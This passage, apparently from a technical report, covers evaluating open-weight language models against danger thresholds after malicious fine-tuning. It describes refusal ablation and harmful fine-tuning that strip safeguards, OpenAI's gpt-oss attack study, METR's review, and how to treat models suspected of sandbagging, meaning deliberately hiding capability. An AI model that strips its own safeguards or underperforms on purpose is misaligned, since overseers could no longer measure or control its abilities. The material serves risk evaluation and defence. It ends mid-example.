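An evaluation needs to compare the released model's general ability with that of both the attacked model and the undefended model. It needs more than one kind of test, because a model defended with TAR kept most of its MMLU score while losing nearly all its ability to do arithmetic problems. Running the same search on the undefended model would show how much time the defence adds.

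The developer's first result for the invented model at the start of this section supported the claim that the model "withstands 5,000 steps of fine-tuning". A more useful claim would be that two outside teams made 400 runs using five kinds of attack, and that the fastest run reached 60% on WMDP-Bio in 310 steps, with the model losing less than 10% of its general ability during that run. Readers could then see what the testers tried and treat 310 steps as the most an attacker would need.

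## Distance to a danger threshold after the strongest fine-tuning

A tester can report a recovery time only if some attack reaches the target score. Often none does, and the model stays below the danger threshold even after the strongest fine-tuning the tester can afford. This threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The tester can still report how far below the threshold the model stayed and estimate how much more an attacker would have to spend to reach it.

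### The score margin and the effort distance

Both quantities come from the same curve. Let $c(\mathcal{A})$ be the cost of an attack, and let $s(\theta;\mathcal{A})$ be the score that a model with weights $\theta$ reaches after it. The best score an attacker can get for a budget $B$ is

$$S(B)=\max_{\mathcal{A}:\,c(\mathcal{A})\le B}\; s(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

An attack can combine fine-tuning with prompts, tools and repeated attempts, and its cost includes the failed runs needed to find it. $S(B)$ never falls as the budget $B$ grows, because an attacker with more money can still choose any cheaper attack.

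For a danger threshold $T$, the score margin at budget $B$ is

$$m(B)=T-S(B)$$

and the effort distance is the smallest budget that closes the margin:

$$B_T=\min\{B : S(B)\ge T\}$$

On a graph of score against budget, the margin is the vertical gap between the curve and the threshold at a given budget, and the effort distance is the budget at which the curve meets the threshold. The whole curve shows both, but a developer who has tested at a single budget knows only the margin there.

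Even that margin is probably too large. Evaluators can't try every attack, so the reported margin, like a measured recovery time, is only an upper bound on the true one.

Neither measure depends on what the model could do in the past. With a threshold of 60%, an unlearned Zephyr-7B would reach the threshold before regaining its original 65.5% on WMDP-Bio. With a threshold of 70%, complete recovery would leave it 4.5 points short, but fine-tuning can also add facts the model never had or teach it to use a tool. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised the score of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging model Oak by far more than its password did. Gains from recovery and from new learning both count towards the threshold, since an attacker can use either.

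### Extrapolating to the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 70 and a developer has tested an invented model at three budgets.

| Budget | Best score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 55 | 15 |
| $100,000 | 62 | 8 |
| $1 million | 65 | 5 |

The last tenfold increase in spending added 3 points. If every further tenfold increase adds the same amount, $g$, the effort distance is

$$B_T = B\times 10^{\,m(B)/g} = \$1\text{ million}\times 10^{5/3} \approx \$46\text{ million}$$

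A small error in the margin changes this cost enormously, because the cost grows exponentially with the margin. At 5 points, the cost looks comfortably out of reach for most attackers, but it would be near \$5 million if the true margin is 2 points and near \$460 million if it is 8. Sampling alone can produce an error of almost 3 points, since a score of 65% on the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 points either way.

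The slope is uncertain too. Between the first two budgets, the score rose by 3.5 points per tenfold increase in budget. At that rate, the score would cross the threshold at about \$27 million. At 2 points per tenfold increase, it would cross at about \$320 million.

These estimates all assume that the score keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of spending, which three data points can't establish. The curve might level off at 68, in which case no budget would be enough. An attacker might instead gain 5 points for very little money by connecting the model to a search engine. Costs can also fall after the test if somebody publishes the data or code for an attack. If all costs fell tenfold, the estimated crossing for the same model would drop from \$46 million to \$4.6 million.

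The effort distance is a measurement only if an attack has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, the margin at a stated budget is more trustworthy, and any estimate of the crossing should include a range that allows for errors in both the margin and the slope.

### What a small budget reaches

The cheapest attacks on an open-weight model only remove its refusals. Multiple-choice tests miss most of the effect, because models rarely refuse such questions in the first place. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, propose a measure that counts both what a model knows and whether it will share it. They call a model's capacity to give accurate, actionable answers to harmful requests its effective dangerous capability, and estimate it as a product:

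$$E=\text{accuracy on WMDP}\times\text{compliance rate}$$

The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. For biology, the researchers measure it on 283 questions written by a language model, and another language model judges the responses. The safety gap is $E$ for a model without its safeguards minus $E$ for the model as released. The researchers would have preferred a single set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they know of no such test, and publishing one would be hazardous.

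They removed the safeguards in two main ways. One was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The other was refusal ablation, which needs no training. It finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. If we multiply accuracy by each of those two rates, the gap between the released and modified versions is about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. These are illustrations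 from rounded figures, but the published curves for both the Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5 families show the same growth.

The growth comes almost entirely from accuracy. Once fine-tuning has removed the refusals, small and large models comply at similar rates, but the larger models are more dangerous because they answer more accurately. We should expect the same pattern in any model family whose accuracy grows with size and whose refusals are easy to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that $E$ stayed below 0.05 at every size for most of the released models, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no increase in risk.

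The formula scores models with little knowledge too high. A model that knew no biology but complied with every request would still score 0.25, because it would get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero turns 55% into 0.40 and 85% into 0.80. On that scale, the largest Llama model has twice the knowledge of the smallest, compared with about one and a half times as much using raw accuracy.

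Dombrowski and colleagues list other limits. The product may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at WMDP's harmless ones. They tested only two model families, both with ordinary safeguards and no special defence against tampering. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 points, and the product doesn't account for this. Refusal ablation left quality almost unchanged, but they couldn't apply it to the 405-billion-parameter model because it was too large for their hardware.

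The toolkit isn't designed to teach a model anything about weapons, so it estimates only the low-cost end of the curve. An attacker with more money could try to raise the first factor in the product as well as the second.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the effects of extensive fine-tuning before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

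The threshold was "High" capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, which the framework also covers, because the model was far from High there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

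OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and perhaps several million dollars for computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. To imitate such an attacker, the researchers used their company's own reinforcement learning system, which few outsiders could match.

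The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with some tuning the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while working on problems from public, in-house and synthetic datasets. Early results showed that the model was furthest from expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added training for that skill. They had OpenAI's o3, a closed model released earlier in 2025, insert errors into published procedures for gpt-oss to find. The training data also included the WMDP biology questions, so a high score on WMDP-Bio would have shown little about the finished model, and they therefore relied on four other tests.

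| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about creating a biological threat | about 20% | above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

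The more detailed expert scores come from OpenAI's model card, a technical document released with the model. On the long-form questions, the model started at 0% because it refused them all, and it ended above the experts. On the two error-finding tests, it stayed below the experts even after the extra training. On ProtocolQA, it scored below the median expert, who was 12 points below the consensus score, so the margin was more than 12 points if we take the consensus score as the threshold.

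Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. This suggests that $S(B)$ rises steeply at small budgets and slowly afterwards, because both changes take far fewer resources than a large training run. But the study doesn't report the best score at each of several budgets, so it provides a margin at roughly one budget and no effort distance.

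They also asked the finished model each question many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't help. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous text out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced, so halving the data evidently had little effect. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* were much stricter, so this result doesn't contradict the slow recovery that O'Brien and colleagues found.

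### Training for cybersecurity

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. They held back the professional-level challenges for testing. The model's score on these improved slightly, by less than the measurement uncertainty. According to the OpenAI model card, the score was 3 points below o3's. In a harder test that simulates an attack on a whole network, no model completed any scenario unaided.

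The two changes that had helped in biology helped little with cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals changed nothing. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. It failed mostly because it managed its time poorly, misused tools or gave up too early. The original training had already worked on these general skills at length, which left less for a short extra run to improve. The researchers also had the model imitate successful solutions and choose among several possible next actions. None of the additional methods added more than four points.

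They did estimate one effort distance, in attempts instead of dollars. An attacker can let a model try the same challenge many times and needs only one success. They fitted the success rate after $k$ attempts with the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for repeated attempts that fail in the same way. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, 400 attempts would be worth only 20 independent ones. By their fit, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could afford that many, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

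This extrapolation is as sensitive to small changes as the one in dollars. In a hypothetical case where $p$ is 6.7% and $\alpha$ is 0.5, reaching 75% takes about 400 attempts. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 instead, it takes about 1,800.

### What the comparison with o3 can show

OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below High capability in both fields, so Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. In biology, they tested o3 with its refusals removed and with a browser. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. In the model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on the hands-on questions too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

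The argument is that o3 is below the High threshold, so any weaker model must be too. The threshold then doesn't have to be stated as a score, but the conclusion follows only if o3 was judged correctly and the tests rank models by the abilities that matter for the threshold. The comparison also covers only the attacks that OpenAI tried. If a better attack had raised gpt-oss above o3, the comparison would no longer have placed gpt-oss below the threshold.

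Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and left out some skills, and their tools were basic. More pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. OpenAI's model card also describes the cybersecurity scores as likely lower bounds.

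They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. But they didn't fine-tune the other three, so the results reflect both the fine-tuning and the differences between the models. When no model was fine-tuned or could browse, another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the tests.

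This last comparison measures how much the release would add to what attackers already had, not how far the model is from the threshold. A model can be above the threshold and still add almost nothing to existing risk if models already available to attackers are above it too.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of AI models. METR received an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier experiment in which OpenAI applied the same method to o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It didn't ask METR to judge whether to release the model.

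METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, according to the model card. Some of these changed the experiment. OpenAI added the training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures aren't online, so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers.

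METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI has not published any, and described the decision as a holistic process that weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't disclose what they were, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

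METR therefore classed this recommendation as partially addressed and the other five urgent ones as implemented. METR had reviewed the work under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text. METR says it made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to the confidential draft, and that its conclusions did not change.

METR also notes a gap in the study's threat model, which covers only adversaries within an assumed budget. A biotechnology company with more money might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights. An attacker could then start from those weights without paying for the earlier training.

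### When the threshold is a judgement

Without a published threshold, outsiders can't calculate how far a model is from it. The expert scores in OpenAI's tests are the nearest substitutes, but whether a model counts as above the threshold can depend on which score is used. On the multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, every model in the comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

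The model card describes the 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same figure as the 80th percentile. An outsider would have to know which description is right to apply the standard to a new group of experts.

We also can't infer the rule from past decisions by counting tests. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests in use before TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI still placed it below High. The exception was ProtocolQA, so METR considered it especially important and made several recommendations about it. A reviewer had suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it as a required part of the assessment, arguing that no other test measured the same thing.

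Relying so heavily on one test makes its precision important. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so each is worth about 0.9 percentage points. The version of TroubleshootingBench used to compare models with experts has 52 questions, so each is worth almost 2 points, and a 5-point margin would be fewer than three questions.

There are good reasons not to base the decision on one score. A test's answers may have leaked, or a model may do well on the test but fail at related tasks. Preparedness Framework assessments therefore treat test results as indications and consider how sound each test is. But uncertainty about the threshold affects the effort distance as strongly as an error in the model's score. If the threshold of 70 in the invented example could be anywhere from 65 to 75, the attacker could reach it after spending anywhere from \$1 million, which they have already spent, to about \$2.2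 billion.

A developer could still rely on judgement in a way that others can check. METR would prefer that developers publish defined thresholds and not revise them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests disclosing any changes to the public or to outside reviewers before the evaluation that uses them. Reviewers could then tell whether the developer had moved the threshold after seeing the score.

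### Measuring the distance in expert help

On OpenAI's simulated networks, a model that fails at the last step of an attack scores 0%, the same as one that fails at the first step, so the score doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. A tester can learn more by giving the model help and recording how much it needs to complete the attack.

OpenAI did a simple version of this by running each scenario with only the goal, then with a rough plan, then with part of the code that solves it. A model that succeeds with the plan is presumably closer to succeeding alone than one that also needs the code. According to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with the plan, though Wallace and colleagues suggest there were some successes with hints.

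Phuong and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed a finer scale in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They measured the help in bits, the unit of information. Choosing one of $n$ equally likely options takes

$$\log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

Suppose an AI agent proposes eight possible actions at each step of a task, and an expert picks the right one. Each choice supplies 3 bits of help. If the expert has to choose five times, the agent needs 15 bits. An agent choosing at random would make all five choices correctly about once in $2^{15}$, or 32,768, attempts.

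Fine-tuning that reduced the help needed from 15 bits to 5 would clearly bring the model closer to the threshold, even if its unaided score stayed at 0%. At 5 bits, the same random agent would succeed about once in 32 attempts, and an attacker could easily make that many on a private machine. The number of bits therefore indicates roughly how many attempts would make up for the missing skill.

The connection is loose, because real agents don't choose at random and their mistakes tend to repeat. The count also depends on the expert, who may overlook a good option, and on the task, since an agent sometimes offers no workable action for the expert to pick. The count can't be used to work out how much training an agent would need, because the right example might teach it all five choices, or thousands of examples might fail to teach it one.

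### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops measuring distance to a danger threshold once most models pass it. OpenAI no longer reports scores on high-school capture-the-flag challenges because they have become too easy. In biology, SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers more than three years of models from nine companies, shows that the leading models have overtaken human experts and are still improving.

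On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work with viruses, the average expert scored 22%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that 2026 OpenAI model. If the expert average were the danger threshold, the margin would be about −32 points. Because the test leaves out the physical work, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model is dangerous or whether doing better than experts on such questions isn't enough to make a model dangerous.

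Saturation can also make a model look safer than it is. If 10% of a test's questions have wrong answers in the key, even a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 90%. $S(B)$ would flatten as it approached that level, even if the model's ability were still growing, and no amount of fine-tuning would reach a threshold set at 92%. Testers can check for this by running the strongest available model on the same questions. If it gets the same score as the model under attack, they need a harder test.

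The comparison with o3 is also dated. At the time of the gpt-oss study, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. A fine-tuned model that is weaker than o3 is therefore below a level that OpenAI's own products had already passed, and OpenAI's later models are further ahead.

If the danger threshold is a fixed level of ability, the release of stronger closed models doesn't change how far gpt-oss was from it in August 2025, but it may mean that gpt-oss is closer to it now. OpenAI's researchers used o3 to create some of their training material, and an attacker today could use a better model for the same job. Because $S(B)$ can keep rising for years after a model's weights are published, evaluators should report the date of a margin as well as the budget.

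## What the measurements can support in a deployment decision

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can point to a fine-tuning test that failed to make the model dangerous. That result is one part of a longer argument, which also depends on who might attack the model, what the test score means and how long the weights will circulate. The full argument has four premises:

1. The attackers who matter can spend at most a budget $B$.
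2. The best test attack within that budget leaves the model below the danger threshold, with room to spare for better attacks that the testers missed.
3. A model that scores below the threshold would give attackers little real help.
4. Methods, data and prices won't improve enough to bring the threshold within the attackers' reach while the weights circulate.

If all four premises are true, the release doesn't give attackers a dangerous model. Fine-tuning experiments measure only the score in premise 2, so the developer needs other evidence for the other three.

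### What attackers can spend

An attacker can use fine-tuning that somebody else has already done and published. In their review of open-weight safety, Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and anyone can download the results. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes two other ways to share the work. A group can train one model across many members' computers, or its members can fine-tune separate copies and merge them. In one experiment the paper cites, training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues consider large-scale merging highly speculative.

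The developer can reply by setting $B$ to the most that anyone, including a company with legitimate purposes, might spend on a version that later becomes public. This makes $B$ larger but still limited. The argument doesn't need to cover a government that could train an equally capable model itself, because that government gains little from the release.

The fine-tuning budget also has to match the capability threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the High level in biology concerns help for novices, while the Critical level covers, for example, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Few novices could run a large fine-tuning job, but one skilled person could do it and pass the model on to them. A developer testing for the High level should therefore set the budget at what a skilled person could use, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

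### How large a safety factor to use

Engineers design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. A developer can apply the same idea to the attacker's budget, to the score, or to both:

$$\hat S(kB)+e<T$$

Here $\hat S(kB)$ is the best score testers reached with $k$ times the attackers' budget $B$, $e$ is an allowance in points for measurement error, and $T$ is the danger threshold. The safety factor $k$ allows for attackers who find a more efficient method than the testers did.

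Nobody knows how large the safety factor $k$ should be. Engineers can choose a factor from long records of loads and failures, but for fine-tuning there are only scattered cases. One is TAR, which outsiders broke in a fifth of the steps its developers said it could withstand. A factor of 2 would have been too small there, and one case can't show that 10 is enough.

Anthropic (2026) describes a related difficulty in its history of its safety policy. The policy's first version called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin to cover further growth in the models. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such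 as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from these gaps to be minimal. A safety factor on fine-tuning requires the same kind of extrapolation, though to better-funded attackers rather than larger models.

A developer can make the factor less arbitrary by spending $kB$ on the test instead of extrapolating to that budget, and by inviting outsiders to search for cheaper attacks. For each past evaluation, it could also record the cost of its own best attack divided by the cost of the cheapest equally effective attack found later. After twenty evaluations, it could choose a factor that would have been large enough in nineteen of them. A large developer has better training systems than most attackers, so its test may already overestimate what an attacker could do with the same money.

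### Why one success outweighs many failures

A successful attack proves that fine-tuning can recover the hidden capability within the budget. A failed search is weaker evidence for a release decision, because it may have missed an attack that would have worked within the same budget.

Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is an even chance that some attack within the budget reaches the threshold. If such an attack exists, the testers find it 60% of the time. If none exists, a lucky score makes them report one 2% of the time. A reported success raises the probability from 50% to 97%:

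$$\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.02}\approx 0.97$$

A failed search lowers it only to 29%:

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.4}{0.5\times 0.4+0.5\times 0.98}\approx 0.29$$

With better testers, who find an existing attack 90% of the time, a failed search would lower the probability that one exists to about 9%. Slow recovery is therefore some evidence that no faster attack exists, but how strong that evidence is depends on the quality of the search, which the developer usually has to guess. A single run that reaches the threshold in 50 steps shows that recovery can be fast, regardless of how good the search was or whether a hundred other runs failed.

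This holds for reaching a score, which isn't the same as becoming dangerous. Fast recovery is strong evidence of danger only when crossing the score threshold indicates dangerous capability, which it doesn't if a model can cross it through test-taking skill alone.

### What a low score means outside the test

A model that scores low from memory can still do well when given the right documents, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did. An attacker with the weights can connect the model to a search engine and switch off any filter on what it retrieves. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web for answers in their field better than novices do, so a model that knows the field may have a similar advantage over one that doesn't. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models. If the advantage is small, a low score without tools is weak evidence of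 what an attacker could do with a search engine.

The obvious remedy is to test the model with tools. OpenAI calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best software currently available for running the model on a task. Its automated tests use scores fixed in advance to indicate quickly whether a model may have reached a threshold. Its "deep dives" check what those scores mean, and can include laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. A laboratory study that found that a model just below the threshold didn't help novices would be good evidence for premise 3. Such studies are expensive, though, so developers can run them on only a few models.

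The test can support a decision to release a model as long as low-scoring models are reliably safe. If some high-scoring models are harmless, the developer will withhold models it could have released safely.

### How long the result has to last

Published weights stay available while fine-tuning gets cheaper. In 2023, Chan and colleagues gave several reasons to expect the cost to fall. Low-rank fine-tuning had cut the number of trained parameters in OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 about 10,000-fold, with little apparent loss of performance. Combining it with quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. Chan and colleagues also thought training data written by other models would probably improve and make specialised datasets much cheaper, though researchers disagreed about such data.

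These savings also help defenders, for example by making it cheaper to train a model that finds software vulnerabilities. Chan and colleagues considered this and still concluded that cheaper fine-tuning would, on balance, lower the cost of a chemical weapons attack by a small group. They were much less certain about the net effect in cybersecurity.

A developer could argue that the result only has to hold until attackers move on to newer models, but this assumes that somebody else will publish a more dangerous one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If a stronger open model appears within a year, the old one may matter for only about that long. The first release may then have added little to the danger, but that doesn't mean the public is safe.

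### What developers' policies ask for

OpenAI's tests are meant to approximate everything the assumed attacker could get out of a model. For models whose weights OpenAI plans to release, the *Preparedness Framework* gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. It says its assessments account for this uncertainty but doesn't quantify it, so the size of the safety margin is a matter of judgement.

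Under OpenAI's framework, a change in how people can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing its weights, can also require a new assessment if the earlier reports no longer apply. Versions that OpenAI itself fine-tunes from a model below the High level ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. When the framework came out, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). The two provisions cover different cases, so testers should fine-tune a model to imitate an attacker before its weights are published, but they needn't test every fine-tuned product.

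For a model at the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. It gives three examples of claims a developer could make about protection against malicious users: the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights undermines all three. OpenAI doesn't present the list as complete, but apart from tamper resistance, it is hard to see what else could protect a published model at that level. The case for an open release therefore depends almost entirely on showing that the model stays below the High threshold.

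Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, calls on developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of specifying tests. Anthropic says it can't yet give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, the argument has to cover theft of the weights as well as ordinary use. For models that could replace rare experts in making new weapons, it also has to cover well-funded groups that steal or modify the weights. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

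These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own plans for the two weapons thresholds include input and output filters, access controls and security measures. It also publishes Risk Reports on its models and aims to have independent outsiders review the reports. This approach does not rule out recovery time as evidence, but a developer would have to explain why a given result shows that the model is safe.

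Regulation is adding further requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has sections on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, on risk tiers for areas such as cyber offence, and on input from outside experts.

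OpenAI is also changing its own rules. In April 2025, the company expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it was still rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On September 1, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. If a developer fixes its safety margin in a policy, its models may therefore become too capable for the policy before the margin has been used much.

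### What developers publish

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models, each from a different organisation, to see which safeguards developers report. The models were released between January and October 2025. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Only the developer of gpt-oss reported tests of deliberate tampering.

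The survey counts what developers reported, and some may have run tests without publishing them. It ends in October 2025, so it can't show whether practice improved with the 2026 releases. For the other nine models in the survey, the documentation gave no measured value for premise 2.

### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights requires the strongest evidence from the measurements because the developer can't reverse it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If a similar problem had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but couldn't have recalled the copies already downloaded.

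The relevant measurement is the highest score after the strongest fine-tuning that $kB$ can buy, with an allowance for falling costs.

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by giving limited access first, which provides some evidence about real attackers before the decision becomes final. Casper and colleagues suggest a fine-tuning service as one possible stage, typically with no restrictions on the training data, because the aim is to see how people would misuse the model once they had the weights. The developer could also publish part of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers, although it is not well known how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

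### Offering a fine-tuning service

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the customer's data, test the finished model, watch how people use it and shut it down. It can also repeat its tests whenever a better attack appears, so it doesn't need to predict the next five years of attacks.

The most important measurement for a deployment decision is whether fine-tuning on harmless data restores the capability. Łucki and colleagues restored most of an unlearned model's WMDP-Bio score with ten harmless passages, which a filter for hazardous text would let through. If a model recovers that easily, the company can't rely on checking uploads and has to test the fine-tuned model or monitor its answers. Filtering uploads is much more useful if the capability returns only after training on hazardous text.

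These controls cost money and can fail. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. A customer can also save a dangerous answer before the company notices. Withdrawing a service prevents further use but can't undo what the customer has already learned.

### Keeping the weights closed when someone might steal them

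To judge the risk from theft, the developer needs the same measurement as for an open release, multiplied by the chance that someone steals the weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights while the model still matters, and an 80% chance that the thief could then fine-tune it past the threshold. The combined chance is

$$0.10\times 0.80=0.08$$

or 8%. Halving either number brings it down to 4%, so the developer can compare the cost of better security with the cost of making the model harder to fine-tune. Given how often outsiders have broken defences against fine-tuning, security looks like the better investment.

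If the concern is stolen weights, the fine-tuning budget in the test should be larger than for an open release where the concern is ordinary misuse, because anyone able to break into a well-protected company probably has money and skilled staff. The thief might also publish the weights, giving everyone access. In either case, a recovery time of a few hours or days offers little protection, because the company has no way to get the weights back.

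### Deploying a model that may be sandbagging

A developer who suspects sandbagging can fine-tune the model to check for a hidden ability. If the score rises, the developer applies the safeguards for the higher score.

If fine-tuning doesn't raise the score, the developer still doesn't know whether the model is hiding a capability. OpenAI allows testers to respond to sandbagging by using an elicitation method that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. OpenAI doesn't spell out how to calculate that bound. One reasonable method would be to compare the model with others of similar size and general ability that show no sign of underperforming. If those models score between 72% and 78% on a dangerous-capability test and the suspect model scores 31%, the developer would treat the suspect model as if it scored at least 78%.

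Wrongly trusting a low score is worse than wrongly doubting it. If the model lacks the ability but the developer doubts the score, users face some unnecessary restrictions, which the developer can relax later. If the model has the ability and the developer trusted the score, the safeguards will be missing when somebody finds the right prompt. This is a reason to use the conservative bound in a hosted service, and not to publish the weights at all until the developer can explain the low score.

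### A worked decision

The invented model described earlier had a best score of 62 after \$100,000 of fine-tuning and 65 after \$1 million, with a danger threshold of 70. If its developer decides that the attackers who matter can spend \$100,000 each, the model stays 8 points below the threshold at today's prices and with today's attacks.

The developer uses a safety factor of 10 to allow for attacks that its testers missed. That is the same as assuming that an attacker with \$100,000 can do what cost the testers \$1 million, so the relevant score is 65. Suppose also that the cost of reaching any given score halves every year. After $y$ years, the same attacker can do what would have cost $10\times 2^{y}$ times as much in the original test. If the score keeps rising by 3 points for every tenfold increase in spending, the attacker reaches

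$$S(y)=62+3\log_{10}\big(10\times 2^{y}\big)$$

The last column of the table adds 2.6 points for sampling error, assuming the test has about as many questions as WMDP-Bio.

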